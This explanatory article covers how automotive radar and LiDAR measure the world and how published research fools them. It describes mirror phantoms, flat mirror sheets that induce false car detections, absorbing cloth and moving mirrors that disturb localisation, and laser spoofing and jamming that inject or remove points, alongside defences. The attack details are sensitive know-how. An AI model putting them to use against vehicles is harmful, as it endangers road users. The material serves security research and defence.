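In principle, a pattern could instead make parts of a surface reflect out of step, so that their echoes cancel or combine in a new direction. That requires phase differences of up to half a cycle, but ink shifts the phase by less than a hundredth of a cycle. If ink covered half of a reflecting surface, the mismatch would weaken the echo by less than 0.1%.

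Colour itself has no effect at 77 GHz. Many dyes do not absorb even 905 nm photons, and a 77 GHz photon has less than a four-thousandth of the energy of a 905 nm photon. Black needs a separate check because it contains carbon, which conducts electricity. However, laser toner is a poor conductor despite its carbon, because it has to hold an electric charge for the printer to work.

By the standard formula for thin films, the ink itself reflects about 0.03% of the power that reaches it. This matters only on a very weak reflector. A loose sheet of paper reflects perhaps 3% at 77 GHz, and a solid layer of ink might strengthen that echo by a fifth, but the measured distance would stay the same. On a metal sign the ink has almost no effect, because the electric field nearly vanishes at the surface of a conductor. The radar therefore cannot read the number on the sign.

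Fog droplets are also around 10 micrometres across, so fog degrades radar much less than it does cameras and LiDAR. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (Nissov and Alexis, 2026) attributes radar's robustness in fog, dust and smoke to its longer wavelength.

### What does set the strength of the echo

Engineers describe how strongly an object returns radar waves by its radar cross-section, *σ*, measured in square metres. It is the area of an imaginary object that would intercept the radar's power over that area, scatter it equally in all directions and so produce the same echo. For an object smaller than the beam, the received power is

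$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G^2\,\lambda^2\,\sigma}{(4\pi)^3 R^4}$$

with *P<sub>t</sub>* the transmitted power and *G* the gain of the antennas, a measure of how well they concentrate it. Power falls with the fourth power of distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. Textbook values are around 10 square metres for a car and 1 or less for a pedestrian. A radar that can just detect the car at 200 metres would therefore detect the pedestrian only out to about 110.

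An object's size, shape and orientation strongly affect its cross-section. A flat metal plate 30 centimetres square, facing the radar from far enough away, has a cross-section of about 6,700 square metres, while a metal sphere 30 centimetres across has a cross-section of 0.07 square metres. Most surfaces are smooth compared with a 4-millimetre wave and reflect it like a mirror, so tilting the plate by less than half a degree nearly eliminates its echo. Much of a car's radar echo comes from a few places, such as edges and inner corners, that send waves back towards the source.

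Electrical properties determine how much of the wave reflects at a surface. Metal reflects nearly all of it. For a material that does not conduct, the share at each surface is

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

where *n* is the refractive index at the radar's frequency. Typical values give about 15% for concrete, 3% for dry wood and 0.005% for expanded polystyrene, which is mostly air.

Printed patterns do not affect radar unless they are made of conductive material. A metal film thinner than an ordinary ink layer can reflect almost all of the radar power that reaches it, so a flat conductive pattern can change the strength and direction of an echo even if it looks ordinary to a person.

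### Objects with weak echoes

Foam is hard for radar to detect, whatever is printed on it. The front and back surfaces of a polystyrene object together reflect at most about 0.02% of the power. By the fourth-power law, a radar that can just detect a metal object at 200 metres would detect the same shape in bare foam only out to about 24 metres. A coat of house paint 0.1 millimetres thick, of any colour, would reflect perhaps 3% and extend the detection range to about 80 metres.

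Shape still matters for foam. A painted foam stunt wall might return a usable echo if it faced the car squarely, but much less if it leaned by a degree or two. The soft dummy cars used in braking tests are mostly foam and fabric, so their makers add radar-reflective material to give them an echo like a real car's.

Weak echoes also have to stand out from their surroundings. Radar software uses a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) algorithm to decide which peaks are objects, with a threshold set from the power at neighbouring distances. In the simplest version that Ordean and Garcia describe, the threshold is the average power at those distances multiplied by a factor that depends on how many false alarms the designer will accept. With 16 neighbours and one false alarm per million tests, the factor is about 22.

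A strong reflector nearby can then hide a weak one. If one of the 16 neighbours holds an echo 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the threshold rises from 22 to about 1,400 times the noise, and a person standing beside a parked lorry could fall below it. A variant that ranks the neighbours and uses one value from the ranking avoids most of this problem, because a single strong echo hardly changes that value. Either version can miss an object without any attack, so an object's absence from a radar's point cloud is weak evidence that the road is clear.

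### Stationary objects at motorway speed

Radar measures speed well, so it easily picks out a moving car. A stopped car is harder to distinguish from the signs, barriers and bridges ahead because they all approach at the same speed. Radar can separate them only by position, and it measures direction coarsely.

A car travelling at 75 mph needs about 160 metres to stop if its cruise control brakes gently, at 3.5 metres per second squared. At that distance, a lane 3.7 metres wide spans 1.3 degrees, and a bridge 5 metres above the road is at an elevation of less than 2 degrees. A radar with eight antennas in a row has an angular resolution of about 14 degrees, which at 160 metres is a width of 40 metres, or nearly 11 lanes. It can estimate the direction of an isolated object more precisely, but not when several stationary objects lie at similar distances.

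Mistakes would be frequent because roads contain many more bridges and signs than stopped cars. If a car passed 30 such structures an hour and its software wrongly placed one in 1,000 of them in its lane, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 33 hours.

Ford's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a certain speed. That threshold is 62 mph according to *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a defect investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and 65 mph according to the NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The company told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and to avoid endangering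 the traffic behind by braking suddenly.

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es, driven hands-free at night at more than 70 mph, hit stationary vehicles. Neither car braked. In Philadelphia, the system that combines radar and camera data detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 metres away. The camera had not detected a threat, so the NTSB concluded that the detection most likely came from the radar. The detection's confidence level was too low for the system to request emergency braking, and by then braking could not have prevented the collision.

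The San Antonio crash is less informative about the sensors, because the module that should have recorded their detections stored nothing. Both drivers were also inattentive, and in Philadelphia another car had swerved out of the way shortly before. Still, nobody had tampered with either scene. A radar that no printed pattern can fool offers little protection if the software discards or discounts its returns.

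Speed makes a large difference. The same model performed well in standard tests with a stopped car ahead, which European testers ran at up to about 50 mph. At lower speeds the car can wait until it is closer, where the radar and camera both locate objects better.

### What imaging radars improve

Recent imaging radars use many more antennas and measure height as well as horizontal direction. Engineers also call them 4D radars, because each point has a three-dimensional position and a speed. They gain resolution by pairing every transmitting antenna with every receiving one. Twelve transmitters and 16 receivers form 192 pairs, which could resolve about 0.6 degrees if they all measured the same direction. At 160 metres, that separates objects 1.7 metres apart, less than half a lane. Designers use some of the pairs to measure height, so the resolution in practice is coarser.

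With this kind of resolution, the software can separate a bridge from a car beneath it, or a roadside sign from a car in the lane, which addresses the main reason for discounting stationary returns. The resolution does not make the echo from foam stronger, although better antennas and longer processing can let a radar detect weak reflectors from farther away.

Radar is still coarser than LiDAR. To match the 0.1-degree resolution of a dense LiDAR, a 77 GHz radar would need an antenna array about 2.2 metres wide, which is wider than most cars, or roughly half that with paired antennas. Nissov and Alexis describe radar point clouds as sparse and noisy, especially from the smallest sensors. They used compact radars on flying robots, so a larger unit in a car should do better.

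Regulation is also leaving less room for systems that ignore stopped vehicles. A US rule that applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph the brakes must activate, but the rule does not specify how much they must slow the car.

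## Mirrors, absorbing materials and shaped objects that mislead LiDAR

Ink hardly affects the distance a LiDAR or radar measures, but other materials can change it. For LiDAR, the formula *d* = *ct*/2 gives the right distance only if the pulse went straight to a surface and came straight back. A mirror sends the pulse somewhere else, and an absorbing cloth can weaken the echo until the sensor misses it. An object with an unusual shape returns accurate points, but together they form a pattern that the detection software misreads. These are all passive attacks, because the attacker places something in the scene and transmits nothing.

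### Shaped objects

Shaped objects came first, and they most resemble printed adversarial patterns. The attacker simulates where each laser beam would hit an object, runs the detector on the resulting points and computes a gradient, as for a printed pattern, but uses it to change the object's surface instead of pixel colours. In 2020 James Tu and colleagues designed a rooftop object that hid cars from a LiDAR detector in about 80% of cases when it was inserted into recorded scans. A year later Yi Zhu and colleagues showed that almost any object would work if the attacker computed where to put it, and they used drones to hold the objects in place outdoors. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) surveys 19 physical attacks on LiDAR perception, including shaped objects, reflective objects and false laser signals.

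LiDAR records shape coarsely, which limits these attacks. At 20 metres, the VLP-16's beams are 70 centimetres apart vertically, so an object that tall gets one row of points, or two at most. A 128-beam sensor with a 45-degree vertical field of view would put five or six rows on it, about 12 centimetres apart. Finer details mostly fall between the beams, and the beams hit different parts of the object as the car approaches.

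A shaped object also has to exploit what a particular network has learned. The LiDAR measures its surface accurately, so a detector with different training may interpret the points correctly. Later attacks used materials that change the measured points.

### Where a mirror puts a phantom

Unlike a matt surface, a mirror reflects the beam in one direction. Unless the beam hits the mirror squarely, it carries on to whatever lies in its path. If it meets only open sky, the sensor records nothing. If it hits a matt object, some of the light scatters back to the sensor via the mirror.

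Let *d*<sub>1</sub> be the distance from the sensor to the mirror and *d*<sub>2</sub> the distance from the mirror to the object. The light covers both legs twice, so the sensor reports

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2} = d_1 + d_2$$

The LiDAR plots the point along the direction of the shot, a distance *d*<sub>2</sub> behind the mirror. If a mirror 10 metres ahead turns the beam 90 degrees to the right, onto a parked car 6 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a surface 16 metres straight ahead.

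A beam leaves a flat mirror at the same angle at which it arrives. The reported point is therefore directly opposite the real one, as far behind the mirror as the real one is in front of it. In vector form,

$$q' = q - 2\,\big((q - m)\cdot\hat{n}\big)\,\hat{n}$$

where *q* is the real point, *q′* the reported one, *m* any point on the mirror and *n̂* a vector of length one perpendicular to it. Every beam that reaches the object by way of the mirror obeys this formula, so the points form a full-size, mirror-reversed copy of the object. The LiDAR records only the part of the copy that is visible through the mirror's frame, as if through a window.

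When a fixed mirror reflects a parked car, the phantom stays in one place, as a real parked car would. If the mirror reflects the approaching vehicle itself, the phantom moves over the ground at the vehicle's speed, like another car driving towards the same spot.

The light reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the mirror reflects a share *ρ<sub>m</sub>* of the light each time, the echo is

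$$P_{\text{phantom}} = \rho_m^2\,P_{\text{direct}}$$

where *P*<sub>direct</sub> is the echo that the object would return if it really stood at the phantom's position. The received-power relation for a matt surface gives *P*<sub>direct</sub>, with *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> as the distance. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81% of the echo, so by itself it dims the phantom only a little.

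Real phantoms are much darker than that. In *MirrorGuard*, a paper on filtering out mirror phantoms, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) found phantoms only 14% to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same range. Two reflections from a good mirror cannot account for this. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the reflected object, a car, because glossy bodywork sends little light straight back.

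### A car that stops for its own reflection

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested mirror phantoms on a real vehicle, a Kia Soul that had a 128-beam LiDAR on its roof and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. They stood about 60 dollars' worth of mirrors at the edge of a junction in a closed car park, angled to reflect the LiDAR's beams onto the approaching vehicle's own body.

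Larger mirrors produced more convincing phantoms. With the smallest mirror area, 0.18 square metres, the detector classified the phantom as an unknown object with low confidence. With twice that area, it classified the phantom as a car with 65% confidence, and with 0.6 square metres its confidence rose to 74%.

Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive at 8 km/h towards the largest set of mirrors. In every successful attack the planner ordered a stop. With the mirrors at one angle, the phantom appeared before the car began to turn. At another angle, it appeared a few metres ahead when the turn was almost complete, so the car braked abruptly. The paper does not give a success rate for these runs.

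A car at 8 km/h needs well under a metre to stop once the brakes are on, so the main danger of a phantom is a collision from behind in faster traffic. Yahia and colleagues tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The lead car braked from 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the following car ran into it. Bouferroum and colleagues repeated the scenario in CARLA with Autoware driving and a following car that reacted after 1.75 seconds. The follower hit the lead car in all five runs with a mirror. The stops were short, with a median of 0.88 seconds in the runs without a follower.

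The confidence of 74% overstates how often the detector is fooled. Bouferroum and colleagues reran a detector of the same type, CenterPoint, on 216 real scans that contained a phantom. At a confidence threshold of 0.35, it labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of them. They used a newer version of Autoware, which may explain some of the difference.

However, the planner stops for any obstacle in the car's path, whatever its label. In the three recordings with the largest mirrors, the phantom was close enough to the car's path to risk a stop in 41 of 85 scans. A driving system that required a confident label before braking would be harder to fool with a mirror, but it would also ignore real debris that the detector can't classify.

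A thermal camera can independently check for a phantom. When Yahia and colleagues used one, the spot where the LiDAR showed a vehicle was the same temperature as its surroundings. But a concrete block or a car parked overnight can also match its surroundings, so a matching temperature doesn't prove that the spot is empty. Hot weather, rain and a dirty lens make the check even less reliable.

### Hiding an obstacle behind a mirror

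Yahia and colleagues also used a mirror to hide a real object. They placed a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary vehicle and put a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles, and Autoware's map marked the space as free.

The map showed free space instead of a gap because an upright mirror reflects flat ground as more flat ground at the same height. A beam from the roof-mounted LiDAR strikes the mirror, reflects back towards the car and hits the road in front of the mirror. The LiDAR plots that point as road behind the mirror, where the cone stands, so a check for missing points would detect little.

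The mirror was an obstacle wider than the cone, so an attacker could use this method to make a car hit the mirror and whatever stands behind it. Nobody has shown this happening, because the autonomous runs covered only phantoms. The car would also have to approach without detecting the mirror's frame or stand, or any dust on the glass. The mirror was easy to spot in the thermal image, as a cool rectangle against the warm road.

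### A flat sheet that a detector reads as a car

The hidden cone shows that a mirror can remove points without leaving a gap. *Invisible but Detected*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, describes an attack called Shadow Hack that creates a gap on purpose. It is an injection attack, although the material it uses only removes points.

A LiDAR on a car's roof normally receives echoes from the road all around it. Another car blocks some of the LiDAR's beams and leaves an area with no echoes behind it, called its shadow. A mirror sheet lying flat on the road also leaves an area with no echoes, because it reflects the beams forwards and upwards, away from the sensor. Some detectors then report a car there.

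Like a printed adversarial pattern, the mirror sheet is flat and misleads a neural network. But it works because of its material, so a colour photograph of it would return ordinary LiDAR echoes.

#### Which materials remove points

Kobayashi and colleagues tested a mirror sheet, an infrared-blocking window film and an infrared-absorbing cloth on the road in front of five LiDARs, at distances of up to 14 metres. They compared the number of points on each material with the number on bare asphalt. The mirror sheet removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of the points on average, depending on the sensor. The film worked well on some sensors but often removed less than half the points on one.

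The cloth removed 99.5% of the points for the VLP-16, but less than 10% for three other sensors at most distances. The paper suggests that the VLP-16 has a weaker laser or a less sensitive receiver.

The received-power relation shows how hard it is to hide a nearby object by absorption. The LiDAR in the earlier example can just detect a surface of 80% reflectance at 200 metres. At 10 metres, the echo from such a surface is 400 times as strong as the weakest detectable one. A sheet lying on the road at that distance meets the beam at a shallow angle, which cuts the echo to about 17% of that strength if the sensor is 1.73 metres above the ground, as in these tests. To disappear, the sheet would have to reflect less than about 1.2% of the light, and an upright surface facing the sensor at the same distance would have to reflect less than 0.2%. A mirror avoids this problem by directing the light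 away from the receiver, which then cannot detect it however sensitive it is.

#### Success on the road

Kobayashi and colleagues then placed a mirror sheet on a real road and recorded 50 scans with a stationary 64-beam LiDAR at each of five distances. They ran two detectors on the scans. The table shows the share of scans in which each detector reported a car that wasn't there.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
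|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The effect is strong but confined to a short stretch of road. PointPillars detected the false car at 10 and 15 metres but not at 5 or 20. A car at 50 km/h covers the 5 metres between the two successful distances in 0.36 seconds, which is about four scans at 10 scans a second. If the effect extended almost to 5 and 20 metres, it would last about 11 scans. The tests did not include braking, and whether a car would brake depends on how many scans its software needs to confirm an object.

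The detectors also counted any object with a confidence above 0.1, the default in the software the researchers used. A higher threshold, such as the 0.35 that Autoware used in the tests of mirror phantoms, would probably reduce the success rate.

In simulation the attack worked over a wider range of distances, from 8 to 23 metres for SECOND-IoU. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the detector's weaker outdoor result to noise in the real measurements. The effective distance also changed with the LiDAR model, because each model's beams hit the road at different intervals.

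#### Why the detectors report a car

The cause is the training data. Both detectors were trained on KITTI, whose annotators used camera images as well as point clouds and labelled cars even when other objects hid them from the LiDAR. Of the 28,242 cars labelled in KITTI, 332 have no LiDAR points on them, and about 10% have ten or fewer. A network trained on these labels can learn to treat an empty area of a certain shape as a sign of a car.

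Kobayashi and colleagues tested this explanation. The attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and on Lyft's driving dataset, which label only objects with LiDAR points on them. When they relabelled KITTI by a similar rule, the attack became much less effective. The relabelling test is more convincing because the scenes stayed the same.

The results also depend on the type of detector. PointPillars and SECOND-IoU divide space into cells and compute features for each cell, so empty cells affect their output. PointRCNN, which first decides which individual points belong to objects, never reported a false car in the simulated tests, although it was also trained on KITTI.

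The attack therefore threatens a particular combination of detector and training data. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that this combination is still relevant, because labels for hidden cars help a vehicle keep track of traffic that is briefly blocked from view. A developer can keep those labels for tracking and leave them out when training the detector, though this might make it worse at detecting mostly hidden cars.

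The sheet also has practical weaknesses. Dents, dirt and raindrops spoil the reflection, wind can move it, and a car driving over it can bend it. But it looks like a puddle from a distance, so other drivers may ignore it. A real puddle is also a flat mirror, so it might cause the same false detections without an attacker.

#### Counting the points in the box

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a defence called BBValidator, which checks the three-dimensional box that a detector reports for each car. It raises the bottom of the box slightly to exclude the road, counts the LiDAR points that remain inside and discards the box if there are too few. With suitable settings, it rejected every false car in 111 scans on which the attack had succeeded. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, stayed within about 0.02 points of its original 77.29 on the KITTI dataset.

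This filter can reject real cars that have few points because they are far away or mostly hidden. KITTI's scoring leaves out many such cars, so average precision may not reflect these errors. When Kobayashi and colleagues set a stricter limit, the LiDAR detector sometimes missed real vehicles, although a camera detector running alongside it still found them.

BBValidator would not stop the phantoms that Yahia and colleagues produced. The phantoms averaged about 97 points in the labelled scans of those recordings, and the strictest minimum tested was 20.

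### Removing mirror phantoms from the point cloud

A defence against mirror phantoms has to distinguish real points from reflected ones, although both come from the sensor's own pulses. MirrorGuard uses the geometry of the reflection to do this. All the beams that produce a phantom hit the mirror, and because the mirror is opaque, a point that appears to lie behind it cannot be a direct measurement. The phantom also tends to be darker than other objects at the same distance.

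MirrorGuard looks for large, flat, upright surfaces in each scan and then for groups of points that appear to lie behind them. If such a group persists over several scans and is dark enough, MirrorGuard deletes its points before any detector receives them. It delays only points in the direction of a suspected mirror. In simulation, these reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. If a real obstacle stood next to a suspected mirror, a car travelling at 30 km/h would cover about 6 metres before the obstacle's points reached the driving software.

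Bouferroum and colleagues tested the filter on nine recordings of the original attack. It removed 96.31% of the points on the phantom vehicle, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. Of the 22.9 million other points in those scans, it removed 483. It took 59 milliseconds per scan without a graphics card, fast enough for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second.

In simulation, Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. The car behind hit the lead car in all five runs without the filter and in none with it.

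Neural networks trained on labelled recordings of the attack came close to these figures under favourable conditions. The best one found 98.38% of the phantom's points with a precision of 97.22%, but only when its training data included recordings with the mirrors at the same angle. It found 50% when the angle was outside the range in its training data. Two published defences against injected laser pulses missed all 191 mirror phantoms they were tested on.

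The nine recordings cover one place, one LiDAR and a speed of about 8 km/h. The simulations cover a wider range of conditions. In them, the filter started to miss phantoms at 35 km/h, in runs where the phantom was visible in only three scans, one fewer than the minimum MirrorGuard needs.

The evidence that the filter leaves real objects alone in ordinary traffic is weaker. Bouferroum and colleagues tested it on two public recordings of city driving, which total 459 scans, or under a minute at ten scans a second. The filter removed none of the points on objects in the car's path. This is reassuring, but cities have many upright flat surfaces that are not opaque, such as the glass walls of bus shelters, with real people behind them. Deleting a person by mistake would be far worse than stopping for a phantom, so the filter needs testing on many hours of ordinary driving before anyone relies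 on it.

An attacker who knows how MirrorGuard works could try to make the phantom brighter. Doubling the brightness of the phantom's points in the real recordings reduced the share MirrorGuard removed to 89.30%. Turning off its darkness test gives about the same result, 89.2%, and makes brightness irrelevant.

MirrorGuard covers only phantoms from a single flat, stationary mirror. It does not cover mirrors that hide real objects, such as the one in front of the traffic cone, or bad weather.

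### Disturbing the car's estimate of its own position

The attacks above mislead a car about what is around it. Similar methods can mislead it about where it is. Many automated vehicles work out their position by matching each new LiDAR scan to an earlier scan or to a stored map. The software looks for the rotation *R* and shift *s* that bring the two sets of points closest together:

$$(R^{*}, s^{*}) = \arg\min_{R,\,s} \sum_i w_i\,\lVert R\,p_i + s - q_i \rVert^2$$

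Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is a point in the new scan, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the matching point in the reference, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the software's confidence in the match. Distinctive features such as corners and posts tend to get high weights. A long blank wall is of little use for working out how far the car has travelled along it.

#### Covering landmarks with absorbing material

In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three scan-matching neural networks on KITTI recordings and removed the areas on which each network relied most. All three became significantly less accurate. In Autoware, hiding only a few of these areas made the estimated position drift noticeably. Lao and colleagues then covered ordinary roadside objects with material that absorbs near-infrared light, and they report that this reproduced the effect in the real world.

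The attacker needs to know the car's route and have a copy of its matching software, or something close to it. The attack also depends on the sensor, since the cloth that Kobayashi and colleagues tested hid the road from one LiDAR and barely affected three others. Absorbing material works better on distant landmarks, whose echoes are already weak, but a sensor may still detect a landmark it passes at close range.

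Lao and colleagues suggest training the networks on altered scans and looking for anomalies. A stored map can help because it shows where a wall or post should be. If the LiDAR receives no echo from that spot and nothing stands in front of it, the software can lower its confidence in the position. Parked vans and roadworks would trigger some false alarms.

#### A moving mirror

A mirror can also add false landmarks. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) placed a motorised mirror beside a route and turned it slowly from side to side. When a mirror turns by one degree, the reflected beam turns by two, so a phantom point 20 metres behind the mirror moves by about 70 centimetres. The matching software treats the surroundings as fixed, so if it accepts the moving points, it attributes part of their movement to the car.

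Nagata and colleagues tested the attack on three systems for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which build a map while estimating the vehicle's position in it. In simulation, the mean position error was between 2.29 and 3.31 metres. Optimising the mirror's position made the error 6.1 times as large as random placement, which suggests that the error with a randomly placed mirror was around half a metre. Some of that may be the SLAM systems' ordinary error.

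The paper cites 0.29 metres as the sideways error that takes a vehicle out of its lane on an urban road. On a real LiDAR the error reached 6.03 metres, more than the width of a lane. Two of the three systems also used inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but still drifted. A production car can also check its position against satellite navigation, lane markings and wheel rotation, which should make an error of several metres obvious, though a drift of 30 or 40 centimetres would be harder to notice.

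Matching software normally discards pairs of points that are too far apart, so the phantom must move only a short distance between scans for the attack to work. A stricter distance limit would reject more of the phantom's points, but it would also reject correct matches when the car turns or brakes sharply.

The LiDAR in the real-world test was an AT128, a recent automotive model that marks its pulses with a fingerprint to reject light from other sources. The fingerprint did not help against the mirror, because the mirror returned the sensor's own pulses.

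## Laser spoofing and jamming of LiDAR

An attacker with a laser can send light into a LiDAR's receiver and choose when it arrives, whereas a mirror can only return the LiDAR's own light. Spoofing sends a false signal that the sensor accepts as an echo of its own light, while jamming floods the receiver so that it loses the real echoes.

### What the receiver accepts as an echo

After each laser pulse, a LiDAR detects incoming light for a fixed time. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives this window as about 667 nanoseconds for the VLP-16. In that time, light can travel to the sensor's maximum range of 100 metres and back. A filter blocks most light outside a narrow band around the laser's wavelength. The sensor treats any strong enough pulse that passes the filter during the window as an echo, whatever its source.

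By the usual time-of-flight formula, a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires produces a point 15 metres away, and one that arrives after 200 nanoseconds produces a point 30 metres away. The sensor plots the point in the direction in which it fired, even if the false light came from elsewhere, so an attacker at the roadside can put a point in the middle of the lane. A strong beam can reach the detector even when the detector points somewhat away from the attacker, probably because some of the light scatters inside the sensor.

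If several pulses arrive in one window, the sensor usually reports one of the strongest. In a jamming attack that is generally a false pulse, as Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, explain. The attacker's light makes a single trip, straight to the receiver, whereas the sensor's own light has to scatter off a surface that sends most of it elsewhere. The received-power relation for a matt surface that faces the sensor lets us compare the two:

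$$\frac{P_{\text{false}}}{P_{\text{echo}}} = \frac{P_a}{P_0}\cdot\frac{\pi d^2}{\rho\,S}$$

*P<sub>a</sub>* is the power of the attacker's laser and *P*<sub>0</sub> that of the sensor's. The real object is at distance *d* and has reflectance *ρ*, and *S* is the area of the attacker's beam when it reaches the sensor. If the lasers are equally powerful and the attacker's beam is a metre wide at the sensor, the false pulse is about 2,000 times as strong as the echo from a white wall at 20 metres, and 50,000 times as strong as the echo at 100 metres. The attacker's distance matters only because the beam spreads on the way. A false pulse that enters the sensor at an angle loses much of this advantage, but it can still be stronger than the real echo.

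### Attacks that predict the sensor's timing

The earliest attack, by Jonathan Petit and colleagues in 2015, relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. A relay can only add delay, so the false point can't appear closer than the attacker. If the attacker is 100 metres away, the pulse and the reply each take 333 nanoseconds, so the false point appears at 100 metres or more, and a car has little reason to brake for an object behind the attacker.

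To make a phantom appear closer than their own equipment, an attacker has to send light before the sensor's pulse reaches them. A false point at 20 metres requires a pulse that reaches the sensor 133 nanoseconds after the sensor fires. From 100 metres away, the attacker must send that pulse 200 nanoseconds before the sensor fires, so they have to predict the shot. This was possible with the VLP-16 because it fires in a fixed, repeating order. In 2017, Hocheol Shin and colleagues used this predictability to place about ten false points nearer than their own equipment.

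Ten false points are too few to pass for a car. When Cao and colleagues repeated the attack against Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, none of the patterns they tried produced an obstacle. Their equipment covered only 8 degrees horizontally, which is 70 centimetres at their target distance of 5 metres, and a car is about 1.8 metres wide. They then computed positions for the false points that exploited weaknesses in Apollo's neural network, much as an attacker computes a printed pattern. This required full access to the network. Direct optimisation succeeded about 30% of the time, and a wider search raised this to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a car waiting at a traffic light from setting off.

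Better equipment has since made that access unnecessary. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023; NDSS 2024) describes an attack that injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16 over more than 80 degrees. A car close ahead produces around 2,000 points over 15 degrees, so the attacker can copy a car's shape directly. The copy is imperfect, as individual points were off by about 10 centimetres and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next.

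The same control over timing allows removal attacks. LiDAR software usually discards very close points because measurements at that range are unreliable. The VLP-16's minimum range is 1 metre, which corresponds to a delay of about 7 nanoseconds. If a strong false pulse arrives sooner than that, the sensor replaces the real point with one less than a metre away, which the software then deletes. In 2023 a team that included Cao removed about 4,000 points this way, enough to hide a pedestrian. The method fails on a sensor with no minimum range, such as the Hesai XT32.

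### Removal without prediction

An attacker who only wants to hide something does not need to predict the sensor's timing. In the high-frequency removal attack, which Sato and colleagues introduced in the 2024 study, the attacker's laser fires so often that at least one false pulse arrives in every listening window. The sensor reports the false pulse in place of the real echo. Because the two lasers are not synchronised, the reported distance is random. If false pulses arrive at intervals of *T*, each false point lands somewhere between zero and *cT*/2 along its beam.

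Jamming can scatter a pedestrian's points along the line of sight, and some fall outside the sensor's valid range and vanish. The rest look like random noise, and a neural network trained on solid shapes detects nothing in them. The sensor still outputs a point cloud, so a system that checks only whether data is arriving would not detect a fault.

In 2017, researchers jammed a LiDAR with a continuous beam, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than 4 seconds. Pulsed jamming is more effective because the laser concentrates its energy in short bursts and needs much less average power.

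### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprints

On a busy road, one car's LiDAR can receive pulses from another's. Newer sensors therefore include features that reduce this interference, and these features also hinder attackers.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between shots. The Livox Horizon, for example, waits between about 4.0 and 4.3 microseconds. An attacker who assumed the midpoint would be wrong by up to 150 nanoseconds, which moves a false point by up to 22 metres. Assuming one extreme could move it by up to 45 metres. These errors distort the shape of a phantom car, so randomisation stops attacks that depend on predicting when the laser fires, but not the high-frequency attack, which puts a pulse in every window whenever the window opens.

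Pulse fingerprinting lets the sensor recognise its own light. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but measurements indicate that the XT32 sends two pulses per point and varies the gap between them from about 250 to 450 nanoseconds. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches. A single false pulse fails this check, and a stream of false pulses passes only if two of them have the right spacing.

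A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but it would cost range. Safety limits cap how much laser energy may enter a person's eye in a given time. If a sensor sends *N* pulses per point, each can have only 1/*N* of the energy, and because echo strength falls with the square of distance, the range becomes

$$R_N = \frac{R_1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A sensor that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach 141 with two and 100 with four. Sato and colleagues suggest 1,550 nm lasers as one way to avoid this loss of range, since the eye tolerates more light at that wavelength. They recommend timing randomisation, which does not reduce range, for every new sensor.

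### Nine LiDARs compared

Earlier spoofing research focused on the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues examined three first-generation and six newer LiDARs, and could accurately place a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. Even the VLP-32c, a larger related model, resisted because it fires two lasers at once, so a false pulse moves both points to the same distance.

The high-frequency removal attack worked much more widely. The table gives the results for the seven sensors that Sato and colleagues measured in detail.

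| Sensor | Protection | Points removed | Share of points in the attacked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 5,358 | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | none | 8,778 | 72.2% |
| RoboSense Helios | timing randomisation | 4,108 | 24.8% |
| Livox Horizon | timing randomisation | about 19,200 | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | timing randomisation | about 206,000 | 91.3% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28 | 43.8% |
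| Hesai XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |

The low figures for the Ouster and the Helios are misleading, and only the XT32's comes from a defence. The Ouster's figure is low because the team could not find suitable lasers for its 865 nm wavelength. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, and in the central part, where cars and pedestrians appear, it lost about as many points as the others.

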